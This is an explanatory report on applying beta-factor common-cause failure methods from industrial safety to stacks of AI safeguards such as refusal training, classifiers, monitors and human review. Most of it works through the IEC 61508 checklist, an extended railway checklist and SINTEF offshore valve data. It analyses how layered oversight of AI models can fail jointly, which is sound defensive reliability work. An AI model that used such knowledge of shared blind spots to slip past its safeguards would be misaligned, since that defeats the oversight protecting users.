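# Adapting beta-factor dependence scoring to layered AI safeguards

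## Dependent failures, the beta factor and the safeguards around an AI model

The beta factor, written β, describes how often redundant safety equipment fails together. It is the share of one unit's failures in which the same event also makes the other units fail. A plant may install two pressure sensors where one would do, so that the second still works when the first breaks. The second sensor protects less than it seems to if the same event can break both. Reliability engineers often estimate β with a checklist, awarding points for measures such as separate cabling or separate design teams and converting the total into a value.

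Companies that deploy AI models also rely on redundancy, putting several safeguards around a model so that harm gets through only if all of them miss it. Suppose two safeguards each miss 10% of harmful requests. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same request 10% of 10% of the time, or 1%. If they tend to miss the same requests, the figure is higher, up to 10%, at which point the second safeguard adds nothing. The range widens quickly with more layers. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) considers ten safety techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if the failures are independent, and once in ten cases if they coincide perfectly.

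The individual miss rates are not enough to determine where in that range a real set of safeguards lies. A checklist that estimated this from how developers build and run their safeguards would help both the developers and anyone who has to assess their safety claims. It is an open question whether the engineers' method can do this for AI.

A demand is an occasion when a safeguard should act, such as a harmful request or a dangerous action by an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks using software tools). A safeguard's miss rate is the share of demands it fails to stop. Several safeguards used together form a stack, and the stack's joint miss rate is the share of demands that every safeguard in it fails to stop.

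### Four kinds of safeguard

Refusal training is a safeguard inside the model that acts while the model composes its answer. Developers train the model to decline harmful requests, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that technique, as Dung and Mai describe it, people judge the model's answers, a reward model learns from their judgments, and further training steers the main model towards answers that the reward model scores highly.

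An input classifier checks the request before the model receives it, and an output classifier checks the answer before it reaches the user, or stops it partway through. Many of these classifiers are guard models, separate models trained to label requests or answers as safe or unsafe.

Monitoring can extend beyond a single exchange to a whole conversation, an account's history or an agent's series of actions. Some monitors run alongside the agent and can stop an action before it takes effect, while others go through the logs afterwards. A developer may also use a judge, a general-purpose language model that rules on each proposed action or text.

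Human review usually comes last. Staff examine cases that a classifier or monitor has flagged, or approve certain agent actions before they run. People can't keep up with all the traffic, so they see only a small part of it. This affects how many layers a stack really has, because if reviewers see only what the monitor flags, they will miss every demand that the monitor misses, however careful they are.

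### Root causes and coupling factors

Two failures are dependent when the occurrence of one changes the probability of the other. The probability that safeguards A and B both miss a demand is

Pr(A and B miss) = Pr(A misses) × Pr(B misses, given that A missed).

In the example the first factor is 10%, so the joint miss rate depends on the second. If the second factor is also 10%, the misses are independent. If it is higher, engineers call the misses positively dependent. It can also be lower when each safeguard is good at catching what the other misses, which brings the joint miss rate below 1%.

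A common-cause failure is a case of positive dependence in which two or more components fail at or near the same time because of one shared cause. This definition is approximate. The field still has no generally accepted one after almost five decades of analysis, according to *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, lecture notes by the reliability engineers Rausand and Lundteigen. Most definitions exclude cascading failures, in which one component's failure causes the next to fail. If reviewers miss a problem because they depend on a monitor that failed to flag it, the failure is closer to a cascade than to a common cause, and a beta factor is the wrong tool for it.

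Engineers split the shared cause into a root cause, which is the basic reason a component fails, and a coupling factor, which is the shared property that exposes several components to it. *Common cause failures in safety instrumented systems*, a study of offshore equipment by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, gives the example of several level transmitters on one vessel. The root cause is a systematic calibration error. The coupling factor is that the transmitters are alike and the same operator calibrates them all, so they all give wrong readings together. The coupling factor causes no failure by itself, but without it the error would have affected only one transmitter.

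A hypothetical AI case has the same structure. A developer builds a chat model and the guard model that checks it from the same base model, whose training data contained very little text in some language. The lack of data is the root cause, and the shared base model is the coupling factor. The chat model may then fail to refuse a harmful request in that language, and the guard model may fail to block the same request. Using one base model for both is a realistic choice, since Dung and Mai note that training a model on feedback from an AI evaluator has worked even when the two began as the same model.

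The distinction matters because it gives two different remedies. The developer can add training text in the missing language, which removes the root cause and should also lower each safeguard's own miss rate. Alternatively, the developer can build the guard model from a different base, which may leave both miss rates unchanged but makes the safeguards less likely to miss the same requests. With the transmitters, the corresponding choices are to train the operator better or to assign a second one. Sometimes only the coupling can be changed. SINTEF mentions snow and sea spray as causes that a plant operator cannot always change, and an AI developer has as little control over what users type.

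### The beta-factor model

According to Rausand and Lundteigen, K. N. Fleming introduced the beta-factor model in 1975. It remains the most widely adopted model of common-cause failure in the nuclear, railway and process industries, as Govardhan Rao (2026), in *Towards an Improved β-factor Estimation for Safety-Critical Railway Systems*, reports. The model takes one channel, meaning one of the redundant units, and divides its failure rate λ into two parts:

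λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ

The first part covers failures that affect this channel alone, and the second covers common-cause failures. β is therefore the fraction of a channel's failures that have a common cause or, equivalently, the probability that a given failure of the channel has one.

For equipment, the next step involves time. A valve may seize up and nobody will know until the next test, so engineers want the average probability that the valve is in a failed state when a demand arrives. With tests at intervals of τ, that average is about λτ/2 for one channel, because a fault that appears at a random moment stays hidden for half an interval on average. For a pair in which either channel is enough to keep the plant safe, the formula is

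average probability of failure ≈ ((1 − β)λτ)²/3 + βλτ/2.

The squared term is the chance that both channels have failed independently, and the other term is the chance that a common cause has disabled both.

An AI classifier that misses one request has not broken down, and it may well catch the next. The natural restatement drops the time and uses the miss rate p per demand:

joint miss rate ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

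With p = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the common-cause term is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and the separate misses add (0.9 × 0.1)² = 0.0081. The total is 0.0181, so the pair misses about 1.8% of harmful requests, compared with 1% if their failures were independent. The β of 0.1 is a placeholder for AI safeguards, taken from hardware. Jones (2025), in the NASA conference paper *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, puts common-cause failures at typically one tenth of all failures.

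The probability that the second safeguard misses once the first has missed is higher than β, because some joint misses are coincidences. In this example it is 0.0181 / 0.1, or about 18%. The two numbers are almost equal when channels fail very rarely, but not at a miss rate of 10%, where estimating β by counting all joint misses would overstate it.

Dependence also matters more as the individual safeguards improve. The formula gives these figures for a pair with β = 0.1:

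| Miss rate of each safeguard | Joint miss rate if independent | Joint miss rate with β = 0.1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1.81% | 1.8 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.108% | 10.8 |
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.0101% | 101 |

Adding a third safeguard with a 10% miss rate would lower the joint miss rate to 0.1% if the safeguards failed independently, but only to about 1.07% with β = 0.1. Further safeguards cannot lower it below 1%, the common-cause term. Jones gives the general rule that redundancy cannot reduce the total failure probability below the common-cause probability, and adds that using more than two or three identical units usually gains little.

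One of the model's three assumptions is that the channels are similar and have the same failure rate. For channels that differ, Rausand and Lundteigen use the geometric mean of the rates, but warn that the result may be unrealistic unless the rates are of the same order of magnitude. Two safeguards that miss 5% and 20% have a geometric mean of 10%, which causes no problem. For a pair that misses 0.1% and 50%, the mean is about 2.2%, and with β = 0.1 the formula gives a joint miss rate of about 0.26%. This is impossible because the two together cannot miss more than the 0.1% that the better one misses alone.

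The model also assumes that a common cause disables every channel. This is true by definition with two channels, but with three or more it tends to make the estimate pessimistic, because a shared cause often disables only some of them. Finally, the model assumes that the failure rate is constant over time. The version for misses per demand assumes instead that p and β stay the same from one demand to the next.

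### Why engineers use checklists

Rausand and Lundteigen list three ways to estimate β: expert judgment, a checklist, or real failure data. Data would be the obvious choice if there were enough. One of their worked examples uses a failure rate of five per million hours, or about one failure per channel every 23 years. If β is 0.1, a redundant pair of such channels will have a common-cause failure about once in 230 years. An operator would have to monitor about 2,300 pairs to expect ten such failures in a year. SINTEF found very few data sources on common-cause failures in the petroleum industry, where the values in use were generally based on expert judgment and figures from nuclear plants.

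A checklist avoids the wait because coupling factors are visible before anything fails. An engineer can see whether two cables share a route, or ask whether the same person maintains both channels. Govardhan Rao credits this approach with making β usable across many industries without detailed failure data for every system. However, someone has to decide how much each answer should count. In a draft of the functional-safety standard IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 1997) acknowledged that it had no data on common-cause hardware failures to calibrate its checklist with, and based its scoring tables on engineering judgment.

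Engineers can model some shared causes directly instead of scoring them. If two pressure sensors draw from the same pipe connection and solids can plug it, an engineer can enter the plugged connection in the reliability model as an event with its own probability. β then covers only the shared causes that nobody has listed. An AI developer whose two classifiers run on one server could treat a server outage the same way.

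A developer with a new stack is in a similar position to the engineer with a new plant. The stack has no operating record, and once it is running, joint misses are not flagged by any of its safeguards. Unlike the engineer, the developer can run ten thousand tests at little cost by sending requests to a classifier, and researchers have begun to measure joint failure among AI safeguards in this way. But a good stack would still produce few joint misses. At a joint miss rate of 0.01%, ten thousand harmful test requests would produce one on average. Test requests may also differ from those that determined attackers will send, and each new version of the model or its classifiers makes the earlier counts less relevant.

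These are good reasons to want a checklist, though they do not show that the existing one would work. The IEC limited its method to hardware and considered it infeasible to model systematic failures, such as those of software. Most failures that concern an AI developer are systematic.

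## The IEC 61508 checklist and how its score becomes a beta factor

The IEC built its checklist on one that R. A. Humphreys published in 1987. Humphreys chose eight factors that affect how often channels fail together. An assessor grades each factor from a, the worst, to e, the best, and each grade carries a weight. Rausand and Lundteigen give the weights as follows:

| Factor | a | b | c | d | e |
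|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separation | 2,400 | 580 | 140 | 35 | 8 |
| Similarity | 1,750 | 425 | 100 | 25 | 6 |
| Complexity | 1,750 | 425 | 100 | 25 | 6 |
| Analysis | 1,750 | 425 | 100 | 25 | 6 |
| Procedures | 3,000 | 720 | 175 | 40 | 10 |
| Training | 1,500 | 360 | 90 | 20 | 5 |
| Environmental control | 1,750 | 425 | 100 | 25 | 6 |
| Environmental tests | 1,200 | 290 | 70 | 15 | 4 |

The assessor adds up the eight weights and divides by 50,000. If all eight grades are a, the weights add up to 15,100 and β is 0.302, or about 30%. If all eight are e, the weights add up to 51 and β is about 0.1%. The notes by Rausand and Lundteigen print b instead of e for this lower extreme, but eight b grades would give a sum of 3,650 and a β of 7.3%.

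Each step up in grade cuts a factor's weight to roughly a quarter, so one poor grade can outweigh good grades on all the other factors. A plant graded a for procedures and e for everything else has a total of 3,041 and a β of 6.1%, about sixty times the minimum. The consultancy AEA Technology refined the scheme in its 1996 Unified Partial Method, which the IEC also drew on.

### Eight categories of questions

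The IEC replaced the five grades with yes-or-no questions about specific measures. Each yes earns points, and a higher total means a lower β. The current edition, from 2010, has 37 questions in eight categories that correspond closely to Humphreys' factors. The point values below come from an earlier draft, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1997), which has two more questions, both about diversity. Anyone scoring real equipment should use the values in the 2010 tables.

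A typical safety system has sensors, a logic unit that determines the response to their readings, and final elements (actuators such as valves) that carry it out. Engineers score these three groups separately because they operate in different conditions. For instance, the logic unit usually sits in a controlled room, while the sensors may be outdoors on pipework.

| Category | Questions (2010) | Sample question, paraphrased | Maximum points (1997 draft) |
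|---|---|---|---|
| Separation | 5 | Are the logic channels on separate circuit boards? | 10 |
| Diversity and redundancy | 9 | Do different people maintain each channel, at different times? | 20 |
| Complexity, design, maturity and experience | 6 | Does the design use techniques with more than five years of success in the field? | 10 |
| Assessment, analysis and feedback | 3 | Did the design reviews consider common-cause failures? | 10 |
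| Procedures and human interface | 8 | Do maintenance procedures forbid moving parts that should stay independent? | 10 |
| Competence, training and safety culture | 2 | Have maintainers learned what causes common-cause failures? | 10 |
| Environmental control | 3 | Do locked cabinets or similar barriers limit access? | 10 |
| Environmental testing | 1 | Has the system passed tests for heat, vibration, interference and other relevant influences? | 20 |

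The maximum score is 100 points, both for logic units and for sensors and actuators, although some questions apply to only one of these groups. Where answers exclude each other, such as low, medium and high self-test coverage, the maximum includes only one of them.

The questions carry different numbers of points. The single question on environmental testing is worth 20 points, twice as much as the whole separation category. Within diversity, a logic unit earns the most points, 7, for using different electrical technologies in the two channels, such as a relay in one and a computer in the other. Having different designers who do not communicate during the design earns 2 points.

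### Extra credit for self-tests

The points for each question fall into two columns, X and Y. Separate circuit boards in a logic unit earn 3 points in X and 1 in Y, while training the maintainers earns 0.5 in X and 4.5 in Y. The basic score is the sum of both columns:

S = X + Y

The columns matter when the equipment tests itself. Many common causes do not disable every channel at the same moment. IEC gives the example of a cooling fan that serves all the channels. If the fan fails, the channels warm up at different rates, and the second channel may fail tens of minutes after the first. A system that tests itself every minute can detect the first failure and shut the plant down before the second occurs.

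Column X holds the points for measures that the IEC expected to work better when self-tests are running. These are mostly measures that separate the channels or make them different, because they tend to lengthen the time between one channel's failure and the next. Column Y holds the points for measures that self-tests do not strengthen.

The engineer looks up a factor Z, which depends on the share of failures the tests can find and on how often they run. For a logic unit, Z is 2 if the tests find at least 99% of failures and run at intervals of less than a minute. It falls to 1 at intervals of one to five minutes and to 0 beyond that. Sensors and actuators get more time, with the full value of 2 for intervals of less than two hours. The score with self-tests is

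S_D = X(Z + 1) + Y.

With Z = 2, every X point counts three times. The engineer can claim this credit only if the response to a detected fault makes the plant safe before the remaining channels fail, usually through an automatic shutdown. IEC thought that process plants could rarely shut down quickly enough. If a plant can't, its programmable electronics get no credit for the tests.

A table in the draft converts either score into a percentage:

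| Score (S or S_D) | Under 45 | 45 to 70 | 70 to 120 | At least 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β, logic unit | 5% | 2% | 1% | 0.5% |
| β, sensors and actuators | 10% | 5% | 2% | 1% |

S gives the value of β for failures that the tests cannot detect, and S_D gives a separate value, β_D, for those they can. If λ_DU is the rate of undetectable dangerous failures in one channel and λ_DD the rate of detectable ones, the rate of dangerous common-cause failures is

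βλ_DU + β_Dλ_DD.

Because S cannot exceed 100, only a system with effective self-tests can reach the last column. For undetectable failures, the lowest β in the draft is 1% for logic and 2% for sensors and actuators.

Adding points and then sorting the total into bands also penalizes neglecting a category less than Humphreys did. A logic unit with full marks in every category has a β of 1%. If it loses all 10 points for procedures, its score falls to 90 but β stays at 1%. The draft's only protection against this is a recommendation that each category should contribute at least a twentieth of the total score.

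The worst values, 5% and 10%, are also far below Humphreys' 30%. IEC explained that it set them lower than usual because users of the standard would also apply its other measures against systematic failure. An AI developer that borrowed these percentages would be assuming the benefit of engineering practices it may not follow.

### A pair of controllers scored with the 1997 draft

Suppose a chemical plant has two identical controllers, either of which can shut down a reactor. Their self-tests run every 30 seconds and find 95% of dangerous failures, and the reactor shuts down automatically when a test finds a fault. Only the measures below earn points.

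| Category | Measures in place | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation | Separate circuit boards; separate cabinets | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| Diversity and redundancy | Hardware self-tests that use the same technology as the channels | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Complexity and experience | Channels linked only for testing and voting; techniques and hardware with over five years of use; over-voltage and over-current protection | 3.5 | 3.5 |
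| Assessment | Common-cause failures considered in design reviews | 0 | 3.0 |
| Procedures | Rule against moving independent parts; self-tests that identify the module to replace | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Competence | Trained designers | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Environmental control | Limited access; operation within the tested range of conditions | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Environmental testing | Full set of tests | 10.0 | 10.0 |
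| Total | | 28.5 | 27.0 |

The basic score is S = 28.5 + 27 = 55.5, so β is 2%. At this coverage and frequency, Z is 1.5, which gives S_D = 28.5 × 2.5 + 27 = 98.25 and a β_D of 1%. The tests can find 95% of dangerous failures, so the overall share of dangerous failures with a common cause is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 2% = 1.05%.

The plant's owner now makes three improvements, which together earn 12 points. Engineers use a fault-tree analysis to find sources of common-cause failure and design them out, they analyse every field failure and feed the results into the design, and the maintainers get their training. S rises to 67.5 and S_D to 111.75, but both values of β stay the same. If the owner then routes the signal cables separately, which earns only 3 points, S reaches 70.5 and β halves to 1%.

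The environmental tests have a much larger effect. Without them, the original system would score 35.5, β would rise from 2% to 5%, and β_D would rise from 1% to 2%.

The draft's own worked examples compare diverse with identical channels and good with poor self-tests. S_D is 126 and β_D is 0.5% for diverse channels with good tests, compared with 44.5 and 5% for identical channels with poor tests. The examples wrongly list β as 2% for a basic score of 44.5. Any score below 45 should give 5%, which the same table correctly lists for β_D at that score.

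### Where the points came from

The IEC admitted in the 1997 draft that it had no data to calibrate the tables. *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation* (Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, 2024) reports that the 2010 edition gives no basis for the value assigned to each question. That edition names Humphreys and the Unified Partial Method as its sources but doesn't explain the choice of measures.

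Those sources do not explain the IEC's weights either. Humphreys gives environmental tests the least weight, 8% of the total when every grade is an a. The 1997 draft gives them 20 points out of 100, tied with diversity for the most. Procedures fell from 20% of the weight, the largest share, to 10 points. The comparison is rough because the two scales work differently, but the methods give the most weight to different factors even though one descends from the other.

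Data are scarce partly because of good self-tests. If a test catches the first channel's failure and the plant shuts down, the second channel never fails, and staff may not record the event as a common-cause failure. IEC also warned that older figures for β were probably invalid for programmable equipment, because they came from technologies without such tests. It accepted that other methods might be preferable where data could support a more accurate β. SINTEF later collected field data on offshore sensors and final elements, but left out logic units because the facilities had no dedicated tags for logic components and there were too few dangerous undetected failures to analyse.

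The checklist has remained restricted to hardware. The title of its annex in the 1997 draft refers to "hardware-related common cause failures", and both IEC (2010) and the draft third edition, which IEC (2025) circulated for a vote in March 2025, keep that scope. The new draft adds methods for estimating β for redundancy on a circuit board and for complex semiconductors, and an annex on estimating failure rates from field data. The IEC's list of significant changes includes no recalibration of the original checklist. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*, a notice from a group whose members help revise the standard, gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

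For software, the IEC relies on required development practices instead of a probability. Under the draft third edition of IEC 61508, a developer may claim to have met the safety target by fulfilling all the standard's requirements.

The method is limited to hardware partly because the beta-factor model estimates the rate of common-cause failures by multiplying β by the rate of random hardware failures, which doesn't measure software complexity. Even for hardware, IEC called the justification for a direct relationship between the two rates "tenuous", but stated that they are correlated in practice. It suggested two explanations. Equipment that often breaks needs more repairs and tests, and each gives a technician another chance to make the same mistake on both channels. Complex equipment also has more parts that can fail, and its designers are more likely to overlook a fault in it.

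The version for AI safeguards multiplies β by a miss rate, so it also assumes that shared misses rise and fall with misses in general. Repair work cannot justify that assumption, because nobody repairs a classifier each time it misses a request. The complexity argument might apply to AI safeguards too, but someone would have to test it.

### Criticisms and replies

Rausand and Lundteigen collect several objections to the checklist. Many questions are ambiguous, even to the people who designed the equipment. In their example, an engineer must say whether all components are "conservatively rated", for instance by a factor of two or more. If one component falls slightly short, the engineer has to choose between full points and none. Rausand and Lundteigen also find the scores somewhat arbitrary.

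A related checklist, BETAPLUS, does not require yes-or-no answers. Reliability, Maintainability and Risk's *Scoring Criteria for BETAPLUS Common Cause Model* lets the assessor record partial compliance by awarding any share of a question's points from 0 to 100%, although two assessors may then disagree about how much credit it deserves. It also gives more points for channels in separate racks than for channels on separate boards, and more again for separate rooms or buildings.

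Another objection is that the checklist gives too many points for diversity. Some industries avoid diverse equipment because it makes a plant more complex and leads to maintenance mistakes, so they lose points for a choice that may be sensible. The railway evidence also casts doubt on the balance between categories. Govardhan Rao compared the standard's defences with historical railway safety data and found that operational factors were the main contributors to common-cause failures, whereas the standard emphasises design. In the 1997 draft, procedures and competence together account for 20 of the 100 points. Humphreys' equivalent factors, procedures and training, make up 30% of the weight when every grade is an a.

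Rausand and Lundteigen also argue that the method does not encourage improvement, since β may not change when an engineer adds one or a few measures. In the pair of controllers, 12 points of improvements changed neither value. A continuous scale would lower β for each added measure, but it would also produce finer distinctions than points not backed by data can support.

The main reply is that working through the list can improve a design whatever the score. In IEC's description, engineers first establish which measures would be an effective defence, and the lower β follows from putting them in place. A team that answers no to the question about training maintainers has found something to fix. Govardhan Rao and colleagues likewise propose reviewing the unfulfilled questions to find measures that could reduce common-cause failures.

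This is a good argument for having a checklist, but not for trusting the β it produces. Govardhan Rao finds that the IEC method often overestimates β, which can lead companies to add unnecessary safety features that make a system more complex and costly. An underestimate would be worse, since a company might then rely on redundancy it does not have.

### An extended checklist with a safety-culture factor

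Govardhan Rao and colleagues, who work at Mälardalen University and the train manufacturer Alstom, wanted to add questions to the IEC checklist. They could not tell how many points a new question should get because they did not know how the IEC had chosen its points, so they replaced the scoring method as well.

Their version adds 33 questions to the original 37 and sorts all 70 into ten categories. Many of the new questions are about people, for example whether operators have more than ten years of experience with the system and whether inspectors are trained in common-cause failures. Another covers separately developed software in different channels, which the IEC had left out of its method.

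The calculation starts with a judgment about the industry's safety culture, which sets a ceiling on β. The ceiling is 10% for a strong culture, 20% for a moderate one and 30% for a poor one. The assessor then answers the questions, with one point for each yes. A category with full marks provides high support, one with at least half marks provides medium support, and one with less than half provides low support. These levels carry 1, 5 and 10 susceptibility points respectively. With ten categories the worst possible total is 100, so

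β = (10 × N_low + 5 × N_medium + N_high) / 100 × ceiling,

where each N is the number of categories at that level. β can range from 1% to 10% in a strong safety culture, the same limits as the IEC's for sensors. In a poor one it can reach 30%, close to Humphreys' maximum.

The proposal gives the example of three pressure sensors that protect a petrochemical plant from overpressure. One category provides high support (1 point), seven provide medium support (5 points each) and two provide low support (10 points each), for a total of 56 points. With a strong safety culture, β is 56% of 10%, or 5.6%. The same answers would give 16.8% if the safety culture were poor, so a single judgment about the industry can triple β.

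The new formula is easier to extend because anyone can add a question or a category without inventing a weight for it. Govardhan Rao and colleagues mention artificial intelligence among the technologies that may require new defences. However, the formula counts every category equally, whether it has two questions or fifteen. It also still leaves some improvements unrewarded. In the separation category, which has 15 questions, any number of yes answers from 8 to 14 provides medium support, so six further measures may leave β unchanged. A question that does not apply counts as a yes, which can make a category look stronger than it is.

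The scoring is now explicit, but the ceilings and the susceptibility points still come from judgment. The pressure-sensor example does not test these values, because the plant is fictitious and Govardhan Rao and colleagues answered the questions for only one category, separation, and assumed the results for the other nine. They plan to evaluate the method with case studies from several industries.

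## Offshore safety equipment: a checklist reweighted with field data

In 2015 SINTEF published checklists whose weights came largely from recorded failures. Its researchers reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six Norwegian oil and gas installations, some of them onshore, but still relied on judgment for several steps.

### Sorting the notifications

Staff write a maintenance notification when they find something wrong with equipment. An average installation produces 300 to 600 notifications a year for its safety equipment. SINTEF collected three to four years of them from each installation, then spent three to five days going through them one by one with the operating staff. The meetings included specialists in automation, mechanics and process engineering, and someone who could look up more details in the maintenance system.

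The reviewers first decided how serious each failure was. For β they counted only dangerous undetected failures, meaning those that would stop the equipment from working when needed and that no automatic self-test had revealed. Staff usually find these during function tests, which are typically done once a year. The reviewers then checked whether other equipment of the same type had failed from the same root cause at about the same time, usually in the same round of tests. If so, they recorded a common-cause event and counted the failures in it.

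Many notifications did not give a cause. Staff often replaced a failed detector without finding out why it had failed, and they had not registered many multiple failures as common-cause failures. Lundteigen, who co-authored the study, explains in *Erfaring med fellesfeil etter driftsgjennomganger* (2016) that the reviewers did not record a common-cause failure when they were in doubt. Some of the events they did record rest on circumstantial evidence. For seven of the eleven pressure safety valve events, the notifications showed only that valves near each other had failed at the same time.

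Excluding failures from the data could also change a result. One installation had 34 failures among flame detectors of an old type, and it replaced all of those detectors. SINTEF excluded these failures, while acknowledging that they could count as a common-cause failure due to poor design. Including them would have raised the share of fire-detector failures with a common cause from 29% to 54%.

In another difficult case, shutdown valves closed too slowly during a fire. They shared a hydraulic unit, which probably had air in its lines after a recent overhaul. SINTEF would ideally model such a unit directly instead of including it in β.

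### Higher values than engineers had assumed

The table compares the new values with those in the 2013 data handbook from PDS, a Norwegian forum of oil companies, suppliers, consultants and researchers.

| Equipment | Units | Dangerous undetected failures | Of these, in common-cause events | β suggested in 2015 | β in 2013 handbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown valves | 1,120 | 279 | 68 | 12% | 5% |
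| Blowdown valves (release pressure) | 228 | 73 | 17 | 12% | 5% |
| Fire dampers | 458 | 44 | 23 | 20% | 5% |
| Pressure safety valves | 2,356 | 148 | 32 | 11% | 5% |
| Gas detectors | 2,239 | 74 | 20 | 15% | 7% |
| Fire detectors | 5,921 | 65 | 19 | 15% | 7% |
| Process transmitters | 1,746 | 112 | 32 | 15% | 6% |

Every new value is more than twice the old one and above 10%, the highest β that the IEC checklist can give for sensors and actuators.

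One likely reason is that the reviewers counted systematic failures, which Lundteigen says caused most of the common-cause events. Nineteen shutdown valves closed too slowly because of badly designed hydraulic connections. Eleven others failed to close because someone had chosen fail-open valves where fail-closed ones were needed. Repeated failures also contributed. Six fire dampers on one air inlet failed a test, then failed again two years later.

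The difference matters for a pair of valves. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association's *Application of IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 in the Norwegian Petroleum Industry* (2020) assumes that a shutdown valve is tested yearly and has 1.9 dangerous undetected failures per million hours. The average probability that one valve fails on demand is then about 0.83%. For two valves, either of which can stop the flow, the beta-factor formula gives a probability that both fail on demand of 0.05% with β = 5% and 0.11% with β = 12%.

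Installations varied widely around these averages. For shutdown valves, β ranged from 5% to 40%. At one installation, every recorded fire-damper failure was part of a common-cause event, while some installations had no common-cause events for certain equipment. SINTEF generally did not find identical events at different installations.

The sample is also smaller than it looks. The 68 common-cause failures of shutdown valves came from only 12 events, and the three largest accounted for 40 of them. One bad design at one installation can therefore change the average a lot.

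Each of these values describes one type of equipment. The reviewers looked for shared causes within each equipment group, so their data do not show how often a gas detector and a shutdown valve fail together. Lundteigen suggests that risk analyses may underrate this dependence between different barriers. A developer who combines a classifier with human review would need data on how often the two fail together.

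### From 24% to 12%

The simplest estimate of β divides the number of failures in common-cause events by the total number of failures. For shutdown valves this gives 68/279, or 24%. For a redundant pair, β should count only failures that both valves share. The simple estimate tends to be too high because it also counts failures shared with any other valve, even one with a different job elsewhere on the installation.

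Another estimate treats each event as if exactly two components had failed. With 12 events and 211 separate failures, it gives

2 × 12 / (211 + 2 × 12) = 10%.

This can be too low, since an event with 19 failures counts the same as an event with two.

SINTEF preferred an estimate that takes account of both the size of each event and the size of the group in which it occurred. Its example uses level transmitters, which had 54 failures. Of these, 41 occurred separately, and the other 13 came from three events with nine, two and two failures. Suppose that the transmitters work in groups of nine. For each failure, one can ask what share of the other eight transmitters failed at the same time. The answer is all of them for nine of the failures, one in eight for four of them, and none for the remaining 41. The average is

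(9 × 1 + 4 × 1/8 + 41 × 0) / 54 = 17.6%.

In general, if event j has Y_j failures and every group has n components, the estimate is

β = Σ Y_j(Y_j − 1) / ((n − 1) Σ Y_j),

where separate failures count as events with Y_j = 1.

The records did not show which components belonged together, so SINTEF had to assume a group size, n. For each type of equipment, it used the size of the largest event. This gives the highest possible estimate for groups of equal size, because a smaller group could not have contained that event. If the level transmitters worked in groups of 20, the same failures would give a β of only 7.4%.

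| Equipment | Share of failures in common-cause events | Events counted as pairs | Estimate using group size | Suggested β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown valves | 24% | 10% | 16% | 12% |
| Blowdown valves | 23% | 13% | 15% | 12% |
| Fire dampers | 52% | 36% | 37% | 20% |
| Pressure safety valves | 22% | 16% | 11% | 11% |
| Level transmitters | 24% | 13% | 18% | 15% |
| Temperature and flow transmitters | 43% | 33% | 33% | 15% |

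Lundteigen describes the last step, choosing the suggested values, as expert judgment based on the three estimates. SINTEF thought that valves should have lower values than detectors and transmitters, and gave both shutdown and blowdown valves 12%, partly because there were only four events for blowdown valves. It considered the fire damper estimates so high that it reduced them to 20%. Temperature and flow transmitters had too few failures for values of their own, so SINTEF gave them the same 15% as other transmitters.

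The published 16% for shutdown valves also appears too high. The largest event involved 19 valves, and with groups of that size, the failures SINTEF lists give about 12.6%, close to the suggested 12%. Getting 16% would require groups of about 15, which are too small to contain that event.

These β values apply to pairs of components. For larger groups, engineers who use the PDS method multiply β by a factor that reflects how often a common cause disables every component. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association lists a factor of 0.5 for three components when any one of them is enough, and 0.3 for four. A β of 12% therefore becomes 6% for three valves and 3.6% for four, but stays at 12% in the plain beta-factor model.

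### Weights from recorded causes

Because β varied so much between installations, SINTEF wrote checklists for adjusting the average to a particular plant. The IEC uses one set of points for all sensors and actuators, whereas SINTEF gave different types of equipment different weights, based on what had caused their failures.

The reviewers divided the causes into design, environmental control, and operation, which includes maintenance and modifications. For shutdown valves, they attributed 45% to design, 20% to the environment and 35% to operation. Pressure transmitters had more calibration mistakes and clogged tubing, and their shares were 25% for design, 35% for the environment and 40% for operation.

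When assigning these shares, the reviewers gave most weight to actual common-cause events, but they also considered single failures that could have affected other units, such as a valve adjusted incorrectly during maintenance. They could divide an event with several causes between categories.

A different way of counting could have produced different weights. Excluding valves on risers (the pipes that carry oil and gas up from the seabed), design faults explain five of the eleven shutdown-valve events, or 45%. But those five include the largest events and account for 42 of the 58 failures with a known count, or 72%.

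SINTEF then divided each category's weight among specific questions. For shutdown valves, the question on response time has the largest weight, 15%, because slow closing was a frequent problem. The user grades the plant's defence on each question:

| Grade | Defence |
|---|---|
| 3.0 | No measure in place |
| 1.0 | Measures no better than the industry average |
| 0.5 | Measures beyond the average, but with a limited or undocumented effect |
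| 0.1 | Measures with a documented, strong effect |

The plant's own value is

plant β = average β × Σ (weight × grade).

A plant with a grade of 1.0 on every question keeps the average β. For shutdown valves, β can range from 1.2% if every grade is 0.1 to 36% if every grade is 3.0. A question about a cause that does not apply to the plant adds nothing to the sum. A question that cannot be answered yet, for example because the plant is still being designed, keeps its original weight.

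SINTEF's worked example for shutdown valves gives these totals:

| Category | Weight | Weight × grade |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Environmental control | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Operation, maintenance and modifications | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.79 |

The plant's β is therefore 12% × 0.79, or 9.5%. One design question is whether the actuators are strong enough to close the valves under all foreseeable conditions. It has a weight of 0.05, and the plant gets a grade of 0.1, so it contributes only 0.005. A question about routines for adjusting how often staff test the valves has a weight of 0.03. The plant has no such routine and gets a grade of 3.0, which adds 0.09.

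If the plant introduced a routine of average quality, the total would fall to 0.73 and β to 8.8%. Under the IEC's scoring, a single improvement of this size would often leave β unchanged.

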